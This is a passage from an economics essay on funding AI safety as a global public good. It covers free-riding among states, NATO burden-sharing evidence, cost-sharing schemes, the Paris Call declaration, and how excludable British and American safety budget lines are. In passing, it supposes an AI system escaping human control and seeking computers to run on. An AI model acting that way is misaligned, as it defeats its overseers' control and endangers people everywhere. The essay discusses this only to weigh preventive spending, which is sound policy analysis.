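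Nuclear security has been getting worse. NTI describes progress during the international summits of 2010 to 2016 and "significant backsliding" since. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history. NTI's *What the data shows* reports that 13 more countries have joined an international committee on nuclear security guidance, but none of them has any weapons-usable material. The weakest-link table assumes that every country wants protection enough to pay for its share, which may not be true of a government that fears its neighbours more than it fears thieves.

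### Sorting AI safety work

An alignment method is a technique for making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Once published, it is a best-effort good because any developer can use it, whoever paid for the research. AI Impacts (2016) reached a similar view using Barrett's categories. It assumed that governments, not companies, would lead the development of AI far more capable than people. It compared the technical problem of controlling such systems to asteroid defence and expected governments to make a substantial attempt to solve it, provided they weren't racing each other.

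Research differs from deflecting an asteroid because nobody knows in advance which project will work. If each national programme has an independent 20% chance of finding a good method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% with two programmes and 49% with three. An ally's programme would therefore reduce the value of the invented country's research by only a fifth, from 20 percentage points to 16. The reduction would be much greater if both teams pursued the same idea.

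Testing and monitoring capacity is largely a total-effort good. Ten more engineers can examine more models, or examine the same one more thoroughly, whichever country they work in. But coverage matters too. In the Oxford-led report *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) classify basic monitoring as a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in one unmonitored country could endanger all the others. Their example of a total-effort good is the joint development of standards for assessing safety.

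Restraint by developers is a weakest-link good if one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. It becomes harder to secure as the number of capable developers grows. If each is independently 95% likely to hold back from a dangerous step, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty.

Barrett has a separate category for mutual restraint, which includes the non-use of nuclear weapons, and AI Impacts puts the risk of one country seizing the benefits of advanced AI in that category. The distinction matters because a country may gain by breaking a restraint. In the weakest-link table, B gets $6 billion by cooperating with A and nothing by refusing. If racing ahead alone were worth $8 billion to B, it would refuse, and A would lose its protection too. Barrett lists enforcement as a difficulty for mutual restraint and cost sharing as unnecessary. A safety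 budget can pay for inspectors, but it can't buy much restraint directly. AI Impacts suggests a treaty, or a taboo like the one that has helped prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

### Doubts about the label

Blomquist and colleagues warn that if AI safety is called a global public good, it may be treated as everyone's responsibility, and the few companies and states that build the most capable systems may escape theirs. That is a fair warning about political rhetoric, but the economic term describes who benefits, not who should pay. A government can accept the term and still make developers pay for safety.

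The overlap between safety and capability is a more serious problem. Better tools for understanding how models work could help people oversee them, but could also help developers build riskier systems. A state that fears its rivals may therefore keep such tools secret, which prevents others from using them for safety. Blomquist and colleagues think monitoring tools, testing procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities than alignment research is. Yet alignment research is the clearest best-effort good, so publishing it would bring the most benefit.

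They also note that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to growth. Such a country is like B when protection is worth only $7 billion to it, and may need money or technical help before it cooperates. Companies may invest less in safety research if governments expect them to give the results away.

### When other developers don't use the method

If only one laboratory uses an alignment method, the method protects the world only from that laboratory's AI. The country that funds the research can't make everyone adopt the result, so it may benefit much less than it would from a best-effort good. How much less depends on how dangerous the other developers are.

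Suppose there are five equally dangerous developers, and a safety method would remove all the risk from any developer that used it. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 4.9%. If four adopt the method, the risk falls to 1%, about four fifths of the possible reduction. But if each has a 90% chance, the total risk is almost 100%, and four adopters reduce it only to 90%. Most of the benefit then depends on the last developer adopting the method, as with a weakest-link good.

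The objection is therefore strong for someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain wherever people build advanced AI without the method. It is much weaker if the total risk is 5% or 10%, like the median answers in the large survey of AI researchers, unless most of that risk comes from the developers least likely to adopt the method. That could well be true, since a careless developer is probably also slow to adopt safety methods.

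Governments can influence whether developers adopt a safety method. American researchers developed polio vaccines that the whole world now uses, and each country that used them protected its own children. A safety method will spread as easily only if it also benefits the developer that uses it. Where it doesn't, rules may help. Barrett's chapter describes how governments negotiated for decades over limits on the oil that tankers released at sea, but could not enforce them. In the 1970s they began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead, under an international agreement. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, and ports could turn away ships without them, so having the tanks became more valuable to shipowners as more ports enforced the rule. By November 2003 the countries in the agreement had almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage.

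A safety method could spread in a similar way if regulators can check for it and large markets require it in every model on sale. Such a rule wouldn't cover military programmes or a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use, and the ministry should allow for these gaps when it estimates what its spending will achieve. If the developers who would adopt the method account for only half of the risk, and the risks from different developers are small enough to add together, the $10 billion breaks even only if universal adoption would cut the risk by at least 0.008 percentage points. That is twice the ministry's original figure.

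## Comparing what one state funds alone with what a coalition funds

A state that funds AI safety alone can spend too little by ignoring the benefit to other countries. It gains from spending another dollar as long as that dollar brings its own people more than a dollar of benefit. Its unilateral optimum is the best budget for a state that counts only its own benefit when nobody else pays. It reaches that budget when the benefit from another dollar falls to a dollar.

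A coalition adds up what the next dollar of spending is worth to each member, and stops spending when that sum falls to a dollar. Economists call this Samuelson's condition, after Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1954. The total spending that satisfies it is the coordinated optimum. This total is never smaller than what one member would fund alone, because the coalition counts that member's benefit along with everyone else's. It may be only slightly larger, or trillions of dollars even when no member would spend anything alone.

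### A worked illustration

The following calculation is not from a published study, and its inputs are round numbers. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade, and that safety spending can reduce this risk towards zero. Every k dollars spent divides the remaining risk by e (about 2.72), which removes about 63% of it. The smaller k is, the cheaper safety is. A dollar reduces the risk by the same amount whichever country spends it, so the risk that remains depends only on total spending.

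At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Scaling up by the American share of world income, roughly a quarter, gives a world total of $13,600 trillion. The calculation leaves out discounting.

Let R be the 1% risk, V the value of the lives that the government or coalition counts, and S the total that everyone spends. The remaining risk is R × e^(−S/k), and multiplying it by V gives the loss still to be expected. One more dollar reduces that loss by (RV/k) × e^(−S/k). Setting this equal to one dollar and solving for S gives the best total:

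**S = k × ln(RV/k)**

ln is the natural logarithm. RV/k is the value of the first dollar spent, so if it is below 1, the best total spending is zero. RV is $34 trillion for the United States and $136 trillion for a coalition of the whole world.

| k | Share of the risk that the first $10 billion removes | Best total for the US alone | Best total for a world coalition | Share of the coalition's net gain that the US achieves alone |
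|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 10 | $583 billion | $722 billion | 99.9% |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $12.2 trillion | $26.1 trillion | 84% |
| $40 trillion | 1 in 4,000 | 0 | $49 trillion | 0% |

The last column compares benefits to the whole world, after subtracting the cost of the spending.

If k is $100 billion, the United States, acting only in its own interest, would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.003%. A world coalition would spend another $139 billion and cut it to 0.0007%. That extra spending would leave the world $161 billion better off, compared with a net gain of $135 trillion from American spending alone. Other countries would free-ride on a huge scale, but this would hardly affect anyone's safety.

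If k is $40 trillion, the first dollar spent on safety is worth $3.40 to the world but only 85 cents to Americans, so the United States spends nothing. No other country has enough at stake to start, so the whole 1% risk remains. A coalition would cut it to about 0.3%. Free-riding therefore determines whether the risk is reduced at all when the first dollars do little to lower it, but makes little difference when they lower it a lot.

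Nobody knows the value of k, and published guesses differ widely. Shulman and Thornley's cautious guess about their $400 billion package implies a k of about $7 trillion, and their preferred guess implies about $1.3 trillion, though most of the package is for pandemics. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP removes half of the avoidable risk, which implies a k of about $45 trillion. The United States has good reason to act alone if Shulman and Thornley's figures are right, but no reason to if Jones's are.

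The size of the risk matters as much as k. If the avoidable risk is 1%, the United States stops paying once k exceeds $34 trillion. If it is 0.1%, the threshold falls to $3.4 trillion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely therefore has more reason to worry about free-riding than someone who thinks it likely, provided both still want the risk reduced.

The larger totals are less reliable than the smaller ones. A budget of $49 trillion is about 40% of what the world produces in a year, or 4% a year if governments spread it over the decade. The formula treats each of those dollars as equally easy to give up, but people would become poorer as they paid and would want to stop sooner than the formula implies.

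### Why the state with most at stake pays for everything

Suppose k is $100 billion and a second country has half as much at stake as the United States. If it acted alone, it would spend $514 billion. But once the United States has spent $583 billion, the next dollar of spending is worth a dollar to Americans and only 50 cents to the second country, which therefore spends nothing.

The two countries might begin by splitting the $583 billion, with the United States paying $400 billion and the second country $183 billion. The second country's last dollar would then bring it only 50 cents of benefit, so it would cut its spending. The United States would find the total too low and make up the difference. The split would be stable only if the United States paid for everything.

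Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states that have enough resources and interest at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. They suggest that great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They also warn that great powers acting without coordination may provoke each other into racing, which would undo some of the good. In the illustration, only spending affects the risk, so it doesn't include that danger.

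Whether the invented country should fund the programme depends on how much the United States actually spends. The invented country's people have about $250 trillion at stake. If k is $100 billion and the United States has already spent $583 billion, the ministry's $10 billion would bring its citizens only about $700 million of benefit, and it should refuse. If nobody has spent anything, the same $10 billion would be worth about $240 billion to them. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending in 2020 was close to nothing on this scale. A ministry that turned down the programme because a richer state ought to pay would therefore be trying to free-ride on spending that may not exist.

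A group of states can also become the largest payer. A coalition of every country except the United States would have three quarters of the world's stake and would want to spend $693 billion. The United States would then have no reason to add anything.

### Evidence from military alliances

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this reasoning to defence in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face a common enemy and would each buy some defence on their own. Big Atlantis values defence more, and in an alliance it still buys as much as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys none.

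This extreme result depends on ignoring income. Protection from an ally frees up money, much like a rise in income, and a country may spend some of that money on more protection. Allowing for this, Olson and Zeckhauser expected small allies to pay something, but less than their share. The AI illustration also ignores income, so its implication that every country but one would pay nothing is probably too extreme.

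Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on the 14 NATO members for which they had 1964 figures. If big allies carry more than their share, the members with the largest economies should spend the largest percentages of their income on defence. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14 members, the correlation between rank by size and rank by defence share was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They judged this statistically significant and found that it held after they allowed for income per person.

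Portugal, the main exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, the second-highest share, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Leaving Portugal out raises the correlation to about 0.73. According to the same figures, the United States had 60% of the members' combined income in 1964 and did 71% of their defence spending, so its allies still paid for 29%.

Economists found little sign of this pattern between the late 1960s and the end of the century. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence that small, poor allies exploited large, rich ones in 2011–2017, even though members had pledged during those years to raise defence spending to 2% of GDP. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American spending gave European allies another reason to free-ride. Many still raised their defence budgets, or announced that they would, according to the Atlantic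 Council, an American think tank. Latvia's cabinet, for example, approved a rise from 2.2% to 2.5% of GDP by 2025.

Olson and Zeckhauser argued that in an all-out war or a time of exceptional danger, a country may want so much security that it doesn't cut its own effort when an ally does more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilising. If governments came to see AI as that kind of emergency, they might free-ride less. Total spending would still be too low, because each ally would ignore the benefit of its spending to the others.

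Free-riding would probably be a bigger problem for AI safety than it is for NATO. Polish troops protect Poland more than they protect Canada, so Poland has a reason to pay for them whatever its allies do. But a published method for controlling AI helps a country that paid nothing as much as the one that funded it.

### Sharing the bill

Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that allies split the cost of each addition in proportion to how much each benefits from it. In the illustration, the United States gets a quarter of the benefit from each extra dollar of safety spending, so it would pay 25 cents of that dollar. It would then support more spending until the next dollar was worth only 25 cents to Americans, and therefore a dollar to the world. Every other member would want to stop at the same total.

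Dividing the whole bill this way can make some countries worse off. The table shows each side's total cost when k is $100 billion. Total cost is what a side pays plus its expected loss from the remaining risk.

| Arrangement | US pays | Others pay | Total cost to the US | Total cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US acts alone | $583 billion | 0 | $683 billion | $300 billion |
| All share the whole bill by benefit | $180 billion | $541 billion | $205 billion | $616 billion |
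| Others pay only for the extra safety | $583 billion | $139 billion | $608 billion | $214 billion |

If the United States would have paid anyway, the other countries lose $316 billion by agreeing to share the full cost. If they pay only for safety beyond what the United States would fund alone, they gain $86 billion and the United States gains $75 billion. A negotiator who wants other countries to join should therefore ask them to add to American spending instead of replacing it.

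But if other countries simply handed over $139 billion, the United States would have a reason to cut its own budget to $444 billion, since that would keep the total at the $583 billion it wants. The other countries could prevent this by matching only what the United States spends above a baseline. If they offered $3 for every dollar it spent beyond $583 billion, each of those dollars would add $4 to total safety spending, and the United States would choose to spend about $35 billion more. The others would add about $104 billion, bringing the total to $722 billion and leaving both sides better off.

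The weakness of matching is that it requires a baseline for what a state would have spent without the offer. No foreign government can observe that figure for the United States, and a state that expects matching money has a reason to understate what it had planned to spend. Past budgets are a poor guide when the danger is changing quickly.

If k is $40 trillion, no state pays alone, so no country would give up free protection by joining a coalition. The coalition would spend $49 trillion, with the United States paying $12.2 trillion. The total American cost, including the remaining risk, would be about $22 trillion, compared with $34 trillion if nobody acts. The other countries would gain too. But the United States would do even better by leaving if the rest carried on. They would spend about $37 trillion without it, and its total cost would fall to about $13 trillion.

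A conditional commitment is meant to remove that temptation. Each government promises to pay only if enough others do, so a country that leaves may end the arrangement. If the others would stop paying, leaving would cost the United States about $12 trillion instead of saving it $9 trillion. But the others have three quarters of the world's stake and would still gain by continuing without the United States, so American officials might reasonably doubt that they would stop.

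Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same difficulty in alliances. A large ally can threaten to withdraw its protection from a small one that won't pay, but it would suffer if the enemy then took over the small ally. It also has the most to lose from cutting its own contribution. They concluded that small countries usually have the stronger bargaining position. Treaties can weaken large members' position further, because once they have promised protection they can't withhold it while negotiating over who pays. By the same reasoning, a coalition funding AI safety should settle who pays before its richest members commit themselves.

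Agreeing on shares doesn't guarantee payment. The United Nations assesses each member's contribution by a formula, and Olson and Zeckhauser reported that many members, especially smaller ones, had failed to meet their quotas. A coalition for AI safety would need some consequence for not paying, such as a country losing its vote on how to spend the money or its early access to test results. The coalition couldn't withhold published research from a country that didn't pay, and withholding many other safety measures would endanger the remaining members.

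Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that, on their cautious assumptions, would bring the United States the same $646 billion benefit as their $400 billion package. The country would lose $354 billion by paying for it alone, so they propose that a coalition split the cost. If Americans receive a quarter of the world's benefit, the measure is worth about $2.6 trillion worldwide. With the cost split in proportion to benefit, the United States would pay $250 billion, and every member would receive about $2.60 of benefit for each dollar it paid.

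The coalition would break even once its members together received about 39% of the world's benefit. The United States would receive 25%, so it would need partners that receive another 14%. If benefits are proportional to national income, that is roughly the combined share of Japan, Britain, France, Canada and a few smaller countries.

### The Paris Call

Those four countries have already signed a joint declaration on AI safety, though without the United States. The declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It adds that others could still join. By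 the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had done so, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories accept the premise of a global public good, agreeing that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone and that protecting citizens is a "collective responsibility". They promise to develop a common framework for testing the most capable models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, create a public repository for testing methods and results, and share warnings about serious incidents. The companies commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

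The declaration does not provide for cost sharing. It has no budget, common fund or formula for contributions. Each government is left to pay for its own testing and each company for its own safeguards, and nobody is assigned to pay for the repository.

Sharing results is still valuable. When one government publishes a test, the others don't need to repeat it, and Sierra Leone can use findings it couldn't afford to produce. But publication also makes free-riding easier, because a government that tests nothing can read the same reports as one that tests a great deal. This doesn't justify secrecy, since sharing a report costs almost nothing, but it does mean the repository needs its own funding. Otherwise, the governments that test the most will in effect pay for everyone.

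The promises would also be hard to make conditional, because a government can tie its payments to other countries' behaviour only if it can check that behaviour. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. On incident reports, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

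The missing signatures matter even more for funding. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The nine governments that signed have about 14% of the world's income. If k is $40 trillion, they would fund nothing even if they pooled their money, because the first dollar they spent would bring them less than 50 cents in benefits. The United States would also fund nothing alone. If it joined the nine, the ten countries together would find it worthwhile to spend about $11 trillion.

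If k is $10 trillion, none of the nine has enough at stake to pay alone, but as a group they would spend about $6 trillion even if neither the United States nor any other country acted. They would have to agree on who pays what, which they haven't yet done for much smaller sums.

The repository would be an easy place to start. Suppose it and the testing behind it cost $100 million a year. If the nine governments split the cost in proportion to national income, Britain would pay about $25 million and Sierra Leone about $50,000. Both could easily afford this. The governments would also learn whether they can collect money from one another before they need to collect much larger sums.

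## Separating protection a country keeps from protection everyone gets

The Paris Call's repository of test results would be open to every government, including those that paid nothing towards it. Vaccines stored in a British warehouse are different, because Britain decides who gets them. A benefit is excludable if a state can keep it for its own people, and most national AI safety budgets pay for both excludable and non-excludable benefits. A ministry that counts only benefits to its own country's people can claim nearly all the value of the vaccines but only a small part of the value of the repository.

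### Sorting a budget line by line

An official can ask of each budget line who it would protect, whether the state could deny that protection to foreigners, and whether it would want to. The last question matters because withholding protection can hurt the country that withholds it. Suppose British testers find that a new AI model will help its users shut down a power grid. The government could keep the finding secret and strengthen only the British grid. But Britain imports electricity from France, where people can buy the same model, so an attack there could reduce Britain's supply. Telling the developer costs almost nothing and may get the model fixed everywhere, so Britain would probably share the finding even if it considered only its own interests.

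If lives are valued in line with national income, a measure that protects everyone in the world equally gives Britain about 3% of the benefit and the United States about 26%. If a state is able and willing to exclude foreigners from the protection, it keeps nearly all of the benefit.

Some budget lines pay for both kinds of protection and need to be split before they are labelled. For example, Britain's October 2026 Budget includes £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the money produces a new vaccine, any country with the recipe can use the design, but a dose given to someone in Britain can't also go to someone in Kenya.

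### Applying the questions to real spending

HM Treasury lists four AI security items, worth £415 million in total. The largest is a £165 million biosecurity initiative, which includes the £65 million. The AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, gets an extra £120 million. Another £70 million pays for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems behind critical infrastructure. The remaining £60 million is for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI to defend British networks. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the wider package, which also supports British technology firms, at more than £700 million.

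The cyber items mostly protect people who rely on British hospitals, banks and power stations. Excluding foreigners takes no effort, since software that protects a hospital in Hull does not protect one in Lyon. A government can also keep emergency food for its own people, and in a famine it would probably want to.

By contrast, every country gets the protection that published alignment research provides. The AI Security Institute has a £5 million fund that gives outside researchers grants of up to £200,000, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Britain could classify the results, but then foreign developers couldn't use them, and a loss of control at a foreign developer would endanger Britain too. Blomquist and colleagues note that intellectual property rules can restrict a safety technique for a while, but that the knowledge usually influences the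 whole field eventually.

Model testing is harder to classify because who benefits depends on how the results are used. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the budget of the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. CAISI's work would include testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and analysing the most advanced Chinese models. A finding protects mostly Americans if American agencies keep it secret and use it to repair their own networks, but if it leads a developer to fix a model before release, it protects people in every country where that model could do harm.

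Incident response also includes both kinds of protection. Blomquist and colleagues see plans for handling incidents as close to a pure public good, because any organisation can copy them without making them less useful to others. But the experts who carry them out are scarce. A team restoring a water company's computers in Bristol can't work in Boston at the same time, and during a widespread attack its government would want it at home.

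Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. A state could require these checks only for orders from its own residents, but travelers could bring back a virus built from exported DNA. Screening in one country therefore protects people everywhere, but it would protect them more if a buyer rejected by one company couldn't try a seller in a country without checks.

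Regulating domestic developers also protects foreigners, since developers usually sell the same model at home and abroad, but it doesn't reach foreign developers. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A rule that kept a dangerous hacking skill out of closed models might therefore delay its spread by only a few months.

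The table shows the results for Britain. The 3% for published research is Britain's share of world income. The other percentages are judgements not based on any study.

| Spending | Who it protects | Could Britain exclude foreigners? | Would it want to? | Share of benefit kept in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Everyone | Not after publication | No | 3% |
| Model tests that lead a developer to fix its model | Everyone the model could harm | No | No | 3–10% (judgement) |
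| Classified model tests, used only to warn British agencies | Mostly people in Britain | Yes | Sometimes, to keep an advantage | 80–95% (judgement) |
| Stronger defences for British networks | Mostly people in Britain | Yes | It has little reason to | 80–95% (judgement) |
| Published plans for incident response | Everyone | Not after publication | No | 3–10% (judgement) |
| Incident response teams | Whoever they help first | Yes | Yes, in a widespread attack | 70–90% (judgement) |
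| Screening of DNA orders | Everyone | Only in part | No | 3–10% (judgement) |
| Stockpiles and emergency food | Whoever receives them | Yes | Yes, in a shortage | 90–100% (judgement) |
| Regulation of domestic developers | Everyone | Only in part | No | 3–10% (judgement) |

### Why protection at home looks like better value

A ministry that counts only benefits at home and ranks its options by benefit per pound will favour those that keep a high percentage of their benefits in the country. In Britain, published research has to do about 30 times as much total good as an emergency food store of the same price to look equally worthwhile. In the United States, it has to do about four times as much. This bias is therefore strongest in small countries.

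Research can still pass a national test, since even 3% of a very large benefit may exceed the cost. But the budget lines that pass most easily may do little about the risk that prompted the ministry's budget.

That is especially true of loss of control. An AI system that escaped human control could do harm in any country, whoever built it. A food stockpile would help people survive some of the possible consequences, such as a long power failure, but it would not help developers keep control of their systems.

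The AI Security Institute (2026), which advises the British government, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

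About 70% of the £415 million in the British package is for biosecurity and cyber defence, and the rest is for the AI Security Institute. This split is only weak evidence of the bias. The institute already had £60 million a year in the plans that DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology department, published a year earlier. Ministers also had a more immediate reason to pay for cyber defence. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That surge came after the Budget, but it suggests the money was meeting a real need.

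American budgets don't fit the pattern neatly either, since they don't always favor protection at home. The White House asked for more money for CAISI while proposing to cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026). A House bill also gave the agency $2.4 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. Even with that cut and CAISI's increase, the cybersecurity agency would have about 86 times CAISI's budget. But much of its work would be necessary without advanced AI, so the ratio is weak evidence of how the government weighs AI risks against each other.

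Blomquist and colleagues point out that presenting AI safety as a matter of national security can attract more attention and money, but may also narrow the range of risks a government considers.

Even protection that a country can keep for itself may not be justified by the national interest. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges that would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. A state could reserve the places for its own citizens, but most citizens wouldn't get one, so they don't expect refuges to do much for people alive today. They think governments should build refuges only if citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the long-term future.

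### A budget with two lines

Suppose the ministry of the invented country has $10 billion to divide between domestic protection and published research on controlling AI. It buys both in blocks of $2 billion, and each extra block does less good than the one before. Domestic protection prevents deaths at home from AI-enabled attacks but does not affect the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. Research lowers the risk that everyone dies. As before, cutting that risk by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $2.5 billion to the country. The effects of each block are invented.

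| Block of $2 billion | Domestic protection: benefit at home | Research: cut in global risk | Research: benefit at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 billion | 0.012 points | $30 billion |
| Second | $40 billion | 0.008 points | $20 billion |
| Third | $25 billion | 0.006 points | $15 billion |
| Fourth | $15 billion | 0.004 points | $10 billion |
| Fifth | $10 billion | 0.002 points | $5 billion |

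A ministry that counts only benefits to its own people buys the five blocks with the largest benefit at home, three of domestic protection and two of research. The country gets $175 billion of benefit, and the global risk falls by 0.020 points. A ministry that gave every life in the world equal weight would count the benefit of research as 160 times larger, so it would spend all $10 billion on research and cut the risk by 0.032 points.

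The national-only rule therefore leaves the global risk 0.012 percentage points higher than it could have been, which means 960,000 more expected deaths. About 6,000 of those deaths are in the invented country, but its domestic protection prevents 25,000, so the ministry has made the right choice by its own standard.

A government would make the wrong choice if it valued research at zero because nobody can measure its effect precisely. It would then spend all $10 billion on domestic protection and leave the global risk unchanged. The country itself would also lose, getting $150 billion of benefit instead of $175 billion. A ministry that can estimate the value of a firewall much more confidently than the value of an alignment method could easily make this mistake.

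Every block in the table is worth more to the country than it costs. The two kinds of spending compete only because the ministry fixed the total at $10 billion before looking at what the money could buy. With $20 billion, it would buy all ten blocks even under the national-only rule, cutting the global risk by the full 0.032 points. If a finance minister wants to limit the bias without giving any weight to foreigners, the simplest way is to appraise each line separately and fund every one that is worth more to the country than it costs.

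### When protection at home helps other countries

Domestic protection often helps other countries too, although the example assumes it doesn't. Attackers can use hacked computers in one country to attack another. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would need computers to run on, so a data centre that kept it out would help to protect everyone. How much other countries benefit depends on which networks the money protects. Securing a data centre for advanced AI may do far more against loss of control than securing a tax office.

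Blomquist and colleagues argue that measures against local dangers often reduce global ones too, and that national rules can become the basis of international ones. Nuclear safety developed mainly through national regulation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station led to safety improvements in the United States that later contributed to international standards. Blomquist and colleagues describe similar histories in aviation and food safety. But the nuclear industry could learn from an accident that had little effect on most of the world, whereas the first serious loss of control over AI might not be so limited.

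The two-line budget can include these wider benefits. If each block of domestic protection also cut global risk by a quarter as much as the matching block of research, the national-only ministry would still buy three blocks of protection and two of research. But its spending would cut global risk by 0.0265 points instead of 0.020. The best possible cut for $10 billion would be 0.033 points, so the shortfall under the national-only rule would shrink by nearly half, from 0.012 points to 0.0065.

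Removing an easy target makes the world safer only if the attacker doesn't move on to another. If one of ten equally vulnerable countries improves its defences, an attacker who doesn't care which country suffers will choose one of the other nine. The better-defended country is safer, but the others are in more danger and the total risk is the same. An escaped AI system looking for computers to run on might do the same. In such cases, a ministry that counts only benefits to its own country may have good reason to pay for better defences abroad, as the United States does when it helps secure other countries' nuclear material.

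Early warning of disease raises the same question of where to stop. The American detection system in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. They mention a worldwide version as an example of a policy that would put too heavy a burden on people alive today. Under that version, the United States might have to pay other countries large fees to monitor their water. An appraisal that counts only benefits to Americans could still justify some monitoring abroad. A monitor at a busy foreign airport might give Americans a week's extra warning of a new virus, and the United States should pay for it if that week is worth more to Americans than the monitor costs.

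## Adding military and economic by-products

A country can gain from AI safety research even if no catastrophe would have happened without it. A technique that keeps an AI system within its instructions may also make a military drone more dependable or a chatbot easier to sell. When spending on a public good also brings the spender a private gain, economists call that gain a joint product. If the gain is large enough, a state may pay for safety research that it would otherwise leave to others.

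### How a private gain changes the decision

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out the general rule. Each unit of some activity costs p. It gives everyone γ (gamma) units of a public good and gives the buyer alone β (beta) units of a private one. The buyer keeps buying until

**p = γ × v + β × w**

Here v is what the buyer would pay for one more unit of the public good, and w is the equivalent for the private good. Without a private gain, β is zero and the buyer stops buying when γ × v falls to the price. With a private gain, the second term leads the buyer to buy more.

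The same test works for a whole project. Cutting the risk by 0.001 percentage points is worth $2.5 billion to the invented country. Suppose a $1 billion research project on controlling AI would cut the risk by 0.0003 percentage points. That cut is worth only $750 million, so the ministry should refuse. But if the research would also save the armed forces $400 million on crashed drones and repeated trials, the total benefit is $1.15 billion and the project passes.

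By-products also reduce free-riding. When safety was cheap and the United States had spent $583 billion, a country with half as much at stake valued the next dollar at only 50 cents and spent nothing. Suppose each of its first dollars also brought it 60 cents in better weapons or exports, which American spending can't provide. The next dollar is then worth $1.10 to it, so it spends. The United States might then cut its own budget, but if it lost some by-products by doing so, it would cut by less than the other country added. Total spending could still be too low for the world because, as *The Private Provision of International Impure Public Goods* points out, no authority above states can make them provide the efficient amount.

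A country may even spend more when others do, if the public good makes its private gain more valuable. Cornes and Sandler use this to explain a change in NATO. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member. Under a later doctrine, which they date to 1973, it planned to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces first, so European members needed troops and tanks of their own. They report that a test on nine allies, which Sandler helped carry out, strongly supported the prediction that members would become less inclined to cut their budgets when others spent more. This may help explain why free-riding in NATO faded after the late 1960s.

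The private gain should count in full only if the country can't get it separately for less. *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* deals with products whose two benefits are also available separately. A shopper who likes both coffee and birds can buy coffee grown under trees where birds nest, or buy ordinary coffee and give money to a bird charity. If a $100 million testing programme would save the armed forces the same $400 million, the ministry should credit the research project with only $100 million of by-products. The project's benefit is then $850 million, so it fails again.

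### Weapons that do what commanders intend

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats reliability as a military need. Breaking Defense quotes its warning that unpredictable models are "challenging to use" in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan calls for hackathons open to outside experts and for a research programme on interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, would lead the programme.

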